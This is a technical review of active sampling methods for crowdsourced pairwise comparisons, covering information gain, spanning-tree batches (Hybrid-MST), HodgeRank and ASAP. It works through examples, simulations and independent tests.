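EIG narrowly ranks B and C, the closest pair, first. A-optimality ranks A and B first by a clear margin, because A's position is the least certain and a vote on that pair improves the estimate of A relative to both other images. The pair with the most uncertain gap, A and C, comes last on both criteria. A researcher who mainly wants a low RMSE has a reason to prefer A-optimality, since RMSE is also based on squared errors in the scores. However, the A-optimal choice depends on how the scores are anchored. Fixing A at zero instead of centring the scores changes the total variance but not the D-optimal choice.

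### Early methods

Glickman and Jensen designed their method for tournaments, where the organiser needs to schedule a whole round of games at once. They calculated the expected information gain of each possible game, then used a matching algorithm to find the set of pairings with the largest total gain in which every player plays once. The method did better than random pairing and the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar results so far, but only in tournaments of at least 16 rounds. Most Swiss-system chess tournaments have fewer than ten. A short tournament may not produce enough results for the more careful calculation to help.

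Pfeiffer, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive Polling for Information Aggregation*, tested the idea with paid voters. They made 12 pictures, each with between 318 and 469 dots, too many to count, and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two pictures had more. Each worker answered one question for 5 cents, plus 5 cents if the answer was right. The researchers ran six trials in which their method chose the pairs and six with random pairs, with 100 votes in each trial.

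After each vote, the method fitted the Thurstone model and approximated the posterior with a normal distribution. For every pair, it then refitted the model twice, once for each possible answer, and calculated how much the distribution of all the scores would change. This computes the same quantity as U, apart from differences in the approximations, but more slowly.

The entropy of the posterior fell faster in the adaptive trials (p = 0.01), which is not very surprising because the method chooses pairs to reduce that entropy. A better test is the log score, which measures how much probability the posterior gives to the true values. The adaptive trials also did better on this score (p = 0.016), though their results varied a lot. The researchers got the "true" values by converting the dot counts to the model's scale, using the votes from all 12 trials.

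The workers gave fewer correct answers in the adaptive trials because the method selected harder questions, and this reduced bonuses by an average of 10%. In one adaptive trial that the paper shows in detail, the final order was right except for two neighbouring pairs, one with 381 and 383 dots and the other with 344 and 355. On the fitted scale, workers pick the picture with more dots only 51% of the time when the difference is two dots, so no method could reliably order the first pair with 100 votes.

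This is good evidence that information gain works with real people, but six trials of each kind is a small sample. Dots are also an easy case, because there is a correct answer and one number describes each picture completely. Pfeiffer and colleagues note that their model assumes equally informed voters who make independent mistakes. Even here the model did not fit perfectly, since workers chose the left picture only about 40% of the time when the two had about the same number of dots. The researchers had placed the pictures at random, so this bias added noise but did not favour any picture.

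### Targeting the ranking itself

Information gain treats all knowledge about the scores as equally useful. Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) object to this in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, describing the information-gain rule in Crowd-BT as a simple heuristic without a well-defined objective. Their method chooses the pair expected to raise Kendall's coefficient the most.

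The method, called approximated knowledge gradient, rescales the strengths $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$ to sum to 1 and models them with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions.

1. For each pair and each possible vote, find the Dirichlet distribution that best matches the updated beliefs.
2. Sort the items by the parameters of that distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that this order has the highest expected Kendall coefficient under a Dirichlet distribution.
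3. Calculate how much the expected share of correctly ordered pairs would rise, and average over the two possible votes.
4. Show the pair with the largest expected rise, record the vote and start again.

They ran 100 simulations with 10 items and 100 votes, and another 100 with 100 items and 1,000 votes. Their method ordered more pairs correctly than random sampling, nearest-pair sampling and, for 10 items, Pfeiffer and colleagues' method. It was no better than random sampling at first, but became better once it had identified which pairs were close. It showed some neighbouring pairs ten times as often as distant ones.

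It was also much faster than Pfeiffer and colleagues' method, taking 0.023 seconds instead of 20 seconds to choose a pair from 10 items, and 0.75 seconds instead of 42 minutes with 25 items. Much of this difference arises because the earlier method inverted a matrix for every possible vote on every pair, which the formula for U avoids.

The comparison with nearest-pair sampling is more convincing because both methods used the same model and differed only in how they chose pairs. The test was less fair to Pfeiffer and colleagues' method. The simulated scores came from exactly the distribution that Chen and colleagues' method assumes, the votes followed the Bradley-Terry model rather than the Thurstone model, and success was measured by the quantity that Chen and colleagues' method is designed to maximise.

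Looking one vote ahead is also riskier when the target is the ranking. Suppose the estimated gap between two items is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. There is a 16% chance that their order is wrong. But a single vote for the lower item would only reduce the estimated gap to about 0.36, so neither result of the comparison would change the ranking. In an exact calculation, the expected improvement in Kendall's coefficient is therefore zero, although several votes could well reverse the order. U is about 0.03 for the same pair and stays above zero as long as the gap is uncertain.

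Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, target the order in a different way. They argue that reducing the uncertainty of every parameter equally is probably wasteful when the aim is to order a list. They derive an upper limit on the ordering error and choose votes to lower it. Their method can also predict scores from features of the items, such as the contents of an X-ray, but with a separate score for each item its rule is to choose the pair with the largest value of

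$$s\,p(1-p)$$

EIG, by comparison, is highest for the pair with the largest s²p(1-p), at least when s is small, so the ordering rule gives relatively more weight to closeness. For the two pairs in the earlier table, the ordering rule gives 0.050 for the well-measured close pair and 0.045 for the uncertain distant pair, so it selects the close pair, whereas EIG is six times higher for the distant one. The ordering rule's choice is reasonable if only the order matters. An estimated gap of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 leaves about a 0.1% chance that the order is wrong, so a vote there would improve the scores but almost certainly not the ranking.

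The mismatch is worse when only the top item matters. If the two worst of 20 images are close together and poorly measured, EIG is as high for a vote on them as for one on two equally close and uncertain images at the top. The previous section's policy of concentrating on models still in contention for first place avoids this waste. Conversely, Bergström and colleagues show that methods designed to find the top k items can be arbitrarily bad at ordering the full list.

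Houlsby and colleagues defend information gain on practical grounds. Minimising the expected loss from a final decision would be ideal, but calculating it often takes a lot of computation, and the researcher may not know in advance how the data will be used. This argument seems fair for a general-purpose set of scores, such as a quality scale for compressed images that many engineers will use. It is weaker for someone who just wants to choose the best model.

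### Greedy choices and wrong models

All these methods are greedy, meaning they choose the best next vote, or at most the best next round, without planning the rest of the experiment. Planning every vote would be better in principle, but the number of possible vote records grows exponentially. Chen and colleagues could calculate the best possible policy for no more than four items. Greedy methods seem to lose little by not planning ahead, at least when they choose votes by information gain. Houlsby and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that this approach can perform close to the optimum.

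A wrong model is probably a bigger problem. U is calculated from the model's win probabilities, and real votes include careless ones. Suppose voters press the wrong button 10% of the time. With a gap of 3, the better item should win 95% of the votes but would win only 86%, and a Bradley-Terry model that makes no allowance for mistakes would estimate the gap as 1.8. A gap of 1 would shrink much less, to 0.78. The estimated scores then depend on which pairs people compare, which an active method controls. An active method also collects few votes on pairs with large gaps, where this error is easiest to see.

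Before any votes, the likelihood gives no estimates, so these methods start from a prior or imaginary votes. Li and colleagues start with one imaginary win in each direction for every pair, and Pfeiffer and colleagues with 0.08 of a win. For 20 images, one win in each direction adds up to 380 imaginary votes, or two standard trials. At first, these votes pull all the scores towards each other and make distant pairs look closer than they are.

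## Choosing many pairs at once with a spanning tree

Expected information gain (EIG) measures the value of one comparison on its own, but a crowdsourced experiment has to hand out many pairs at the same time. Filling a batch with the highest-EIG pairs can work badly. With 20 images, the 19 best pairs could all be among the same seven images, leaving the other 13 out of the batch. The pairs can also provide overlapping information. Votes on A against B and on A against C already carry some information about the gap between B and C, so adding B against C to the same batch gains less information than its EIG.

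Hybrid-MST, the method of Li and colleagues, instead chooses a batch that connects all the items. A spanning tree is a set of n-1 pairs that connects n items without forming a loop. For 20 images it has 19 pairs, and every image is in at least one of them. The minimum spanning tree is the one with the lowest total weight, so if pairs with a high EIG get low weights, the batch is both informative and connected. The matching method of Glickman and Jensen also covers every item, but it splits 20 players into ten separate games.

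### An example with four items

Suppose four items have the following EIGs, and the batch has room for three pairs.

| Pair | EIG | Cost (1/EIG) | Top three | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.10 | 10.0 | yes | yes |
| AC | 0.09 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| BC | 0.08 | 12.5 | yes | no |
| CD | 0.05 | 20.0 | no | yes |
| BD | 0.04 | 25.0 | no | no |
| AD | 0.01 | 100.0 | no | no |

The top three pairs leave out D. Prim's algorithm, which Li and colleagues use to find the tree, starts from any item and repeatedly adds the pair with the highest EIG that joins a connected item to an unconnected one. From A, it adds AB and then AC. BC has the next highest EIG, but B and C are already connected, so the algorithm skips it and adds CD. The tree has a total EIG of 0.24, compared with 0.27 for the top three pairs.

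The algorithm only compares edge weights to see which is smaller, so any weight that decreases as EIG increases gives the same tree. If the weight is minus the EIG, the minimum spanning tree is the one with the greatest total EIG, so the tree found with 1/EIG also has the greatest total EIG.

That total is an upper limit on what the batch will yield. The votes yield less whenever one result would help to predict another, which can happen even in a tree. Suppose the ten portraits and ten landscapes from the first section all have similar estimated scores, and that the scores are precise within each group but the gap between the groups has a standard deviation of 1. Every portrait-landscape pair then has a high EIG, and the tree consists entirely of such pairs. All 19 votes measure nearly the same thing, the gap between the groups, so together they yield less than half the sum of their separate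 EIGs. The next round's posterior accounts for this overlap, but only after people have cast the votes.

### The Hybrid-MST algorithm

Each round of tree sampling has five steps:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes so far.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix of the scores from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood.
3. Calculate the EIG of every pair with the formula for U in the previous section.
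4. Give each link a cost of 1/EIG and find the minimum spanning tree with Prim's algorithm.
5. Show the n-1 pairs to voters, add their votes to the record and start again.

The second step needs a small trick. Normally the covariance matrix is the inverse of minus the Hessian H, but here H has no inverse, because adding the same number to every score leaves the likelihood unchanged. Li and colleagues add a row and a column of ones, with a zero in the corner, and invert the larger matrix:

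$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -H & \mathbf{1} \\ \mathbf{1}^T & 0 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}$$

The first n rows and columns of C are the covariance matrix of the scores. This is equivalent to making the scores sum to zero.

The method is called hybrid because it chooses single pairs at first and switches to trees later. Until the experiment has collected one standard trial, it shows only the pair with the highest EIG and waits for the vote. Li and colleagues chose this threshold by simulation. They tested 10, 16, 20 and 40 items with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the votes reversed, and ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times. When 40% of votes are reversed, an image that every voter prefers gets only 60% of the votes. Single-pair selection was generally better before one standard trial, and the tree was better after that, especially when many votes were reversed.

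The switching rule can delay the use of batches in large experiments, which need them most. Li and colleagues say that a large crowdsourced experiment easily reaches one standard trial, but Mikhailiuk and colleagues say that large real datasets barely do. For 200 items, a standard trial is 19,900 votes. In a simulation of this size by Mikhailiuk and colleagues, Hybrid-MST reached their target accuracy after 10,550 votes, when the published rule would still be choosing one pair at a time. A researcher with hundreds of items would probably have to use trees from the beginning and accept slightly worse choices early on.

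Mikhailiuk and colleagues also tested the tree's effect separately by running their own method, ASAP, with and without it on 20 items with scores between 0 and 5. ASAP recalculates the posterior of every score from all the votes. Without the tree, it compared some items much more often than others, and the resulting loss of accuracy grew as votes accumulated. They saw the same pattern for narrower and wider ranges of scores.

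This is a little surprising, since single-pair selection always uses the latest votes. A pair's EIG also falls as it collects votes, so an exact calculation should not keep choosing the same few items. But neither test used an exact calculation with a correct model. ASAP ignores the correlations between scores, and the model fitted in the simulations by Li and colleagues did not allow for reversed votes. The tree may help partly because it limits the effect of errors in the EIGs. It does not guarantee balance, because a tree can be a star in which one image appears in all 19 pairs.

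### Graph shape and error

Connecting all the items is enough to give them scores on one scale, but some connected graphs give much more accurate scores than others. Each link acts like an electrical resistor with resistance 1/(m p(1-p)), where m is the number of votes on that pair and p is the win probability. The variance of the estimated gap between two items is the resistance between them, so it adds up along a chain of links and falls when extra routes connect the items.

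In the three-image example from the first section, the direct link between B and C has a resistance of 0.20, and the route through A has a resistance of 2.01. In parallel, the two routes have a resistance of 0.18. The square root of this is 0.43, the same standard deviation that the covariance matrix gave.

The next table applies this to 20 images of nearly equal quality, with 1,900 votes spread evenly over the links. The last column is the root-mean-square standard deviation over all 190 gaps.

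| Shape | Links | Votes per link | Typical error of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 190 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Star (one image against all others) | 19 | 100 | 0.28 |
| Circle | 20 | 95 | 0.38 |
| Two full groups of ten, joined by one link | 91 | 21 | 0.39 |
| Chain | 19 | 100 | 0.53 |

The star and the chain are both spanning trees with 100 votes per link, but the chain's typical error is almost twice as large. In the star, any two images are at most two links apart, while the ends of the chain are 19 links apart.

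*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves how fast these differences grow with the number of items when the design is fixed in advance. With n items and N votes, the worst-case total squared error grows as n²/N for the complete graph and the star, but at least as n³/N for the chain, the circle and the two joined groups. To keep the same average squared error when the number of items doubles, the first two shapes therefore need about twice as many votes, and the other three need at least four times as many. The better rate also holds for expanders, which are graphs where each item has few links but every group of items is well connected to the rest. The paper recommends expanders over the complete graph for small experiments because they don't need votes on every pair.

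The same researchers tested five graph shapes on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities. Each task had 140 workers, and each worker was randomly assigned a graph shape. The complete graph generally gave the smallest error and the chain the largest, as the theory predicts.

The proofs rely on the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how many votes link each pair. This eigenvalue, called the algebraic connectivity, is zero if the graph is in separate pieces and small if only a few votes connect its parts. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, get sharper results by using the graph's electrical resistance. They prove that with many votes on each link, the relative error of Bradley-Terry strengths scales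 with the square root of this resistance, and that no estimation method can do much better.

Sports schedules have the same problem. American college football teams play mostly within their own conferences, which resemble the groups in the table. *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs* (Osting, 2012) proposed schedules for the 2011-12 season that had the same number of games but gave much more information about the ranking, mainly by having more games between conferences.

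All this assumes that a vote on one pair is about as informative as a vote on another, which is roughly true when the items are close in quality. When they are far apart, the chain can be a very good design. Suppose the 20 images are evenly spaced, with a gap of 1 between neighbours. Using the 1,900 votes on the 19 neighbouring pairs then gives a smaller typical error than spreading them over all 190 pairs, because the results for most distant pairs are nearly certain. A star would work poorly here, since even the middle image would almost always lose to the best and beat the worst. An active method can move towards the chain as it learns the order, whereas a fixed chain can only be set up if the order is already known.

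Repeating one arbitrary tree is a poor substitute for building new ones. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ranked 45 language models using votes from AI judges. They kept the number of votes fixed and varied how many of the 990 possible pairs received them. With a single random spanning tree of 44 pairs, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.61 with the ranking from all pairs. Doubling the number of pairs to 88 raised the correlation to 0.82, and adding more pairs helped less and inconsistently. Hybrid-MST avoids this problem by building a new tree every round, so the combined graph can soon become much denser than any single tree.

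Estimates from sparse graphs also depend heavily on the model, which calculates the gap between distant items by adding up the gaps along the path between them. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that this dependence is unavoidable. In parametric models such as Bradley-Terry, a connected graph is enough for the estimates to approach the truth as votes accumulate. Under weaker assumptions, which don't require win probabilities to follow a particular formula, no number of votes is enough for some connected graphs.

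### HodgeRank-based sampling

If the shape of the graph matters so much, one could choose pairs from the shape alone, without looking at any votes. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, tested this. HodgeRank finds scores by least squares. It records each vote as y = 1 if i wins and y = -1 if j wins, and chooses the scores that minimise

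$$\sum_{\text{votes}} \big(y - (s_i - s_j)\big)^2$$

If the errors are normal with constant variance, the Fisher information is proportional to the graph's Laplacian and does not depend on which items won. The vote-free version of the method therefore picks the pair that, to a good approximation, raises the algebraic connectivity the most. With this version, a researcher can prepare the whole schedule before collecting any votes and hand it out to any number of people.

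The other version, usually called Hodge-active, uses the votes and picks the pair with the highest EIG. Under the same normal approximation, the posterior has an exact formula, and updating it after a vote takes very little computation. On one set of videos, 100 runs took 18 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for Crowd-BT, which also estimates each voter's reliability.

In 1,000 simulations with 16 items, where about a third of the votes were wrong, the two versions had similar Kendall coefficients, and both did better than random pairs. The vote-free version does not use votes to find close items, so its advantage over random pairs came entirely from a better-connected graph. In a replay of real votes on videos, Hodge-active did slightly better. But it is more sensitive to bad votes, and the vote-free version was sometimes more efficient when the early votes included outliers.

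### Votes saved in experiments

In the 60-item simulation by Li and colleagues described earlier, the full design with 15 standard trials took 26,550 votes. Hybrid-MST needed 77.1% fewer to match its Kendall coefficient and 74.9% fewer to match its Pearson correlation or RMSE. In numbers of votes, the three active methods needed:

| Method | Kendall | Pearson | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-MST | 6,100 | 6,700 | 6,700 |
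| Hodge-active | 4,100 | 8,300 | 7,500 |
| Crowd-BT | 5,700 | over 26,550 | over 26,550 |

Hodge-active's weaker scores probably come from recording votes as 1 and -1. A gap of 1 gives an average vote of 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so least squares underestimates large gaps relative to small ones. This distorts the scale but doesn't necessarily change the order.

The three-quarters saving in votes is measured against 15 full trials, which is a generous baseline. Those trials would take 74 hours at ten seconds a vote, and Mikhailiuk and colleagues describe them as rarely feasible. A random design is a more realistic alternative. Li and colleagues included one, HodgeRank on random graphs, and found that its scores were less accurate than those of all three active methods, but they gave no percentage for the saving. A random design spreads its votes about as evenly as a full one, so the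 saving over random pairs at the same high accuracy is probably similar. The saving could be quite different with only one or two standard trials.

The real-data tests used two collections of votes from experiments by Xu, Xiong and colleagues. One has 38,400 votes by 209 people on 10 videos, and the other has 43,266 votes by 328 people on 15 images. Each video or image had 16 distorted versions. Li and colleagues replayed each experiment 100 times. Hybrid-MST always had the best Pearson correlation and RMSE. With few votes, Hodge-active still had a slightly better Kendall correlation, though its lead was smaller than in the simulation. Hybrid-MST caught up or overtook it as more votes came in. Li and colleagues recommend Hodge-active for people who only want the order and can run no more than two or three standard trials.

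Independent tests have mostly produced similar results. Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023), in *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology*, replayed the same two collections and added a simulated one. With 1.5 standard trials, a tenth of the usual benchmark, the active methods' results had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 with the full results. Hodge-active had the highest Spearman correlation when there were few comparisons, and Hybrid-MST and ASAP did better when there were more. All three did better than choosing pairs at random.

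Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, raise the question of how much of the benefit comes from information gain. Their method, Sort-MST, builds a tree that favours pairs with similar Elo scores, without calculating uncertainty. If closeness is the only criterion, the minimum spanning tree links each item to its neighbours in the current ranking. In simulations with 8, 16 and 32 items, Sort-MST consistently produced the most accurate ranking, and its Pearson correlation was similar to Hybrid-MST's in many conditions. When the votes were very noisy, its correlation could be higher than Hybrid-MST's, perhaps because noise makes the estimated information gains misleading. Webb and Picinali have not yet tested the methods with real listeners, but plan to.

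### Time saved by batches

Batches can save a lot of time even when they don't reduce the number of votes. Li and colleagues assumed that watching two videos and voting takes 15 seconds. For 100 videos, 99 comparisons chosen one at a time by EIG would take about 30 minutes, including three seconds of computation before each one. With the tree, computing the whole batch takes about three seconds, so 99 people working at once would finish in 18 seconds, including the computation.

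This is the ideal case. If one person made the same 99 comparisons one after another, they would take about 25 minutes, and the only saving would be in computation. Real experiments fall somewhere in between, because people start at different times and the researcher can't build the next tree until the slowest voter finishes. The number of items also fixes the size of the batch. With 20 images and 50 people online, a tree contains only 19 pairs, so 31 people would have to wait unless the researcher showed some pairs to more than one person.

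## Updating every score or only the two compared

After each vote or batch, an active method has to update its scores before choosing what to compare next. A vote involves only two items, but it can change what we know about the others. If voters have already compared B with C many times, a new vote between A and B is also evidence about how A compares with C. Updating every score uses this indirect evidence but takes more computation, so some methods update only the two items just compared.

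### A three-item chain

Suppose voters have compared B with C 40 times, with 20 wins each, and have never compared A with anything. The three scores have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The 40 votes show that B and C are about equal, but not whether they are better or worse than A. The scores of B and C are therefore strongly correlated (0.91), and evidence that lowers B's score should lower C's by 91% as much.

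Now a voter prefers A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with a normal approximation to the posterior, the scores change as follows.

| Item | Full update | Pair-only update |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.38 | +0.41 |
| B | -0.20 | -0.04 |
| C | -0.18 | 0 |

The pair-only update leaves C unchanged and, more surprisingly, hardly moves B. It keeps a separate mean and variance for each score but no correlations, so after the 40 votes it gives B a variance of 0.10. The correct variance is 0.52, because those votes compared B only with C. As a result, A's estimated lead over each of the other two is about a quarter too small.

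Updating only the two compared scores also distorts the values used to choose the next pair. Just before the new vote, the true expected information gain (EIG) was 0.13 for A against B and 0.011 for B against C. The pair-only method would calculate 0.10 and 0.022. It would still prefer A against B, but by less than 5 to 1 instead of 11 to 1. When many pairs have similar values, errors of this size could easily change which one it picks.

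The pair-only column comes from assumed density filtering, a standard way to process votes one at a time. It uses the current distributions of the two scores as the prior and applies the new vote. The result isn't exactly normal, so the method replaces it with normal distributions that have the same means and variances, then discards the vote. TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, updates players' ratings in much the same way.

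Because this method never goes back to earlier votes, the scores depend on the order of the votes. If the vote for A had come first, it would have lowered B, and the 40 later votes between B and C would have pulled C down too. An exact full update gives the same scores in any order.

### Message passing in ASAP

ASAP (Active SAmpling for Pairwise comparisons), the method of Mikhailiuk and colleagues, recalculates every score from all the votes, and repeats this for each vote it might collect. It makes this practical by using a factor graph, which is a network linking unknown quantities to the constraints on them. Each item has a node for its score, linked to the score's prior. Each vote adds a node for the difference between two scores, linked to the result of the vote.

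The calculation passes normal distributions, called messages, along the links:

1. For each vote, take the distributions of the two scores implied by their priors and all the other votes.
2. Subtract one from the other to get a distribution for the difference, including the voter's noise.
3. Apply the vote. If A won, the difference must be positive, so cut off the negative part. Replace what is left with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.
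4. Work out what this implies for each of the two scores, and pass it back to them.
5. Repeat for all the votes until the distributions stop changing.

The third step makes this a form of expectation propagation, which uses the same approximation as assumed density filtering but keeps and revisits every vote. In the chain, the vote for A lowers B's score. This changes the messages from B to its 40 votes with C, which in turn lower C's score.

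Message passing is still approximate because repeated votes on a pair create loops in the graph, and evidence that travels around a loop is counted more than once. In the chain, the means would be about right, but B's variance would be about 0.09, no better than in the pair-only method. ASAP also stores no correlations between scores.

### Trial votes and skipped pairs

ASAP calculates the EIG directly from its definition. For each pair, it adds a hypothetical win for one item to the record, recalculates all the scores and measures how far the posterior has moved, then repeats this with a win for the other item. It then chooses a batch with a minimum spanning tree, as Hybrid-MST does.

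Some results are nearly certain, so ASAP randomly skips many pairs instead of doing two full recalculations for each. For each of an item's pairs, the chance of evaluation is the probability that the weaker item wins, divided by the highest such probability among that item's pairs. If an image would win 50%, 70% and 98% of votes against three others, the chances of evaluating those pairs are 100%, 60% and 4%. Dividing by the highest value ensures that every item has at least one pair evaluated.

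Skipping cut the computation by up to 80% without visible loss of accuracy. It saves nothing at first, when all the scores are equal, and most when the items are far apart. When the items are close together, the saving rises and then falls, because the gaps estimated from the first few votes are too large.

### An unexplained √2

ASAP uses a version of the Thurstone model. If item i's score has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, Mikhailiuk and colleagues give the win probability as

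$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{ij}}\right), \qquad \sigma_{ij}^2 = \sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2+\beta^2$$

where β is the voter's noise, which they set to 1. The √2 does not follow from their definitions. They say that the difference between the two scores is normal with variance $\sigma_{ij}^2$, and the chance that such a difference is positive is $\Phi((\mu_i-\mu_j)/\sigma_{ij})$. The factor appears in their pseudocode too, so it is probably not a typing error.

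The √2 may come from Thurstone's Case V, where it reflects separate noise in each item. If the scores are known exactly, both $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are zero and the formula reduces to Case V with σ = 1. A gap of 1 then gives a 76% win rate, compared with 84% without the √2. The simulation figures given here use the 76% convention.

When the scores are uncertain, however, the printed formula doubles their variances as well as the noise. A consistent version would divide by $\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2+2\beta^2}$. For a gap of 1 and a variance of 0.5 for each score, the printed formula gives 69% and the consistent one 72%. The difference slightly affects how ASAP weights the two possible votes and which pairs it skips, but is unlikely to change the results much.

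### Computing costs

One run of message passing takes time proportional to n + t, where n is the number of items and t is the number of votes so far. There are n(n-1) possible trial votes, so choosing one comparison takes O(n²(n+t)) time. Assumed density filtering updates only the two compared scores, in a fixed time regardless of t, which reduces the total to O(n²). Mikhailiuk and colleagues call this version of their method ASAP-approx.

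For 20 items and five standard trials, n + t is 970, so ASAP does hundreds of times more work than ASAP-approx. With twice as many items and the same number of standard trials, each choice takes about four times as long with ASAP-approx and about 16 times as long with ASAP. Batches reduce the work because the method chooses only once every n-1 votes, or ten times per standard trial with 20 items.

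In timing tests, ASAP was the slowest method on a CPU. It ran faster on a GPU than the other methods did on a CPU, but that isn't a like-for-like comparison.

### Simulations and replays

The simulations of 20 items described earlier ran for up to 15 standard trials. ASAP had the lowest RMSE by a clear margin in all three score ranges, although in the widest range it was no better than the others for about the first two standard trials. ASAP-approx was slightly but consistently better than Hybrid-MST and Hodge-active. Crowd-BT and a method based on TrueSkill did well in the widest range but were among the worst in the narrowest.

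By Spearman correlation, information-based methods as a group had no clear advantage over sorting, but ASAP was the best in the two narrower ranges and one of the best in the widest. In the widest range, it reached a correlation of 0.99 within five standard trials.

After three standard trials, ASAP had spread its comparisons almost evenly in the narrowest of the three ranges and concentrated them on neighbouring items in the other two. It is therefore close to a full design when all the items are similar.

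The replays of real votes gave similar results. ASAP was the most accurate method on the image data, by both RMSE and Spearman correlation, and was also the most accurate on the video data. Hybrid-MST and ASAP-approx were about equally accurate on the images, but Hybrid-MST was better on two of the videos when there were few votes.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues also calculated how long each method would take to reach an RMSE of 0.15 if every comparison took five seconds.

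| Items | ASAP | Hybrid-MST | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 minutes (about 480 votes) | 120 minutes (about 1,440 votes) | 67% |
| 200 | 9.8 hours (7,065 votes) | 14.6 hours (10,550 votes) | 33% |

For 200 items, 7,065 votes is only 0.355 standard trials, so most pairs are never compared. The scores were spread over a range of 5, so neighbours were about 0.025 apart on average, a sixth of the RMSE. The scores would be good enough to tell a good image from a mediocre one, but not to rank similar images reliably.

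### Reasons for ASAP's lead

The simulated votes came from the Thurstone model, which ASAP also fits. This probably gave ASAP only a small advantage over Hybrid-MST, which fits the very similar Bradley-Terry model. The replays used real preferences, but the computer drew each vote independently, whereas a real person may cast dozens of votes in a row that all reflect their own tastes.

ASAP's developers ran all these tests themselves, but the tests seem fair. They used the original code for Hybrid-MST, Hodge-active and Crowd-BT where possible, and one of them, Rafał Mantiuk, also co-wrote the Hybrid-MST paper. They calculated the final scores the same way for every method, so the differences in accuracy came from the choice of pairs.

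It is less clear that full updates explain ASAP's lead over Hybrid-MST, as Mikhailiuk and colleagues suggest they do. Hybrid-MST calculates the EIG only from the gap between the two items' scores, but as explained earlier, this loses nothing if the posterior is exact. It also refits all the scores after every batch and keeps the correlations between them, so it would avoid the mistakes in the three-item chain. ASAP differs from Hybrid-MST in other ways too, including its prior, its approximation to the posterior and its use of trees from the start.

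Comparing ASAP with ASAP-approx is a better test, because they differ mainly in how they update the posterior. ASAP was clearly more accurate, so full updates seem to help a method that ignores correlations. They probably help less when a method keeps the correlations.

### Independent tests

Other researchers have not found such a clear lead. ASAP did well in the replays by Mohammadi and Ascenso described earlier, but so did Hybrid-MST. In their simulation of 16 versions of an image, where they reversed 10% of the votes, Hodge-active was clearly best on Pearson and Spearman correlation. That simulation had only one reference image, and its results were noisy.

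*Predictive Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Mohammadi, 2023) replayed the image votes again to test a new method that chooses all the pairs before the experiment starts. The new method had the best Pearson correlation, followed by Hybrid-MST. Hodge-active had the best Spearman correlation, also followed by Hybrid-MST. ASAP led on neither measure. But these tests measured only correlations, and ASAP's advantage in its developers' simulations was clearest on RMSE, so the results do not really contradict each other.

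Mohammadi also raises practical objections to active sampling in general. A server may need to run the algorithm after every vote, which is hard to build into a simple crowdsourcing website, and laboratories running the same experiment would have to coordinate. Sampling in batches means running the algorithm less often, but the laboratories would still have to coordinate.

ASAP may also share the weakness that Webb and Picinali found in Hybrid-MST when votes are very noisy. They did not test ASAP, but its model, like Hybrid-MST's, does not account for mistaken votes.

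*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) keeps the correlations that ASAP discards by sampling from the joint posterior of all the scores. Resampling for every possible vote would be too slow, so the method uses a quick normal approximation to predict each vote's effect. It then chooses the pair expected to change the order most, reduce uncertainty about the ranks most, or separate the scores best.

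They argue that choosing pairs by local uncertainty can waste votes. In their example, C is fairly good and E loses to everything, but nobody has compared C with E, so a method that looks at each pair separately may give them equal chances of winning. Yet in their simulations, local uncertainty gave the best rankings at low and moderate noise. One of their new rules, which aims to separate the scores, did better only at the highest noise levels. Considering a vote's effect on every item therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice, at least when the effects are approximate.

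### ASAP in practice

Researchers who study images and video have used ASAP in real experiments. The Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) lists it among its tools in *Datasheet for ASAP*. *HDRSDR-VQA* (2025), a collection of video quality scores, used it to choose pairs. So did *Dichoptic Foveation* (2026), an experiment in which 31 people judged images that differed between the left and right eye.

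The largest of these experiments is *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026), a study of how viewing distance and screen brightness affect the visibility of video compression. Thirty people made 25,762 comparisons on two large televisions placed side by side. The researchers used ASAP only to choose the pairs, then fitted the scores with a separate Thurstone model. Each comparison used two versions of the same video at the same brightness, so the data split into 32 groups of at most about 18 items. There was an average of roughly 800 votes per group, or about five standard trials for the larger groups. That is enough for most methods to do well, and far more than the 0.355 standard trials in the 200-item simulation.

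*GitRanking* (Sas, Capiluppi and colleagues, 2022) used ASAP to rank a much larger list of 301 topics that programmers use to label software projects, from general ones such as "science" to specific ones such as "convolutional neural networks". Eight computer scientists picked the more general topic in each pair they were shown. There are 45,150 possible pairs, and the researchers expected, from the results of the ASAP paper, to need about a third as many votes. They collected 5,281 and concluded that the ranking had become stable at about 5,000, which is about a ninth of the number of possible pairs.

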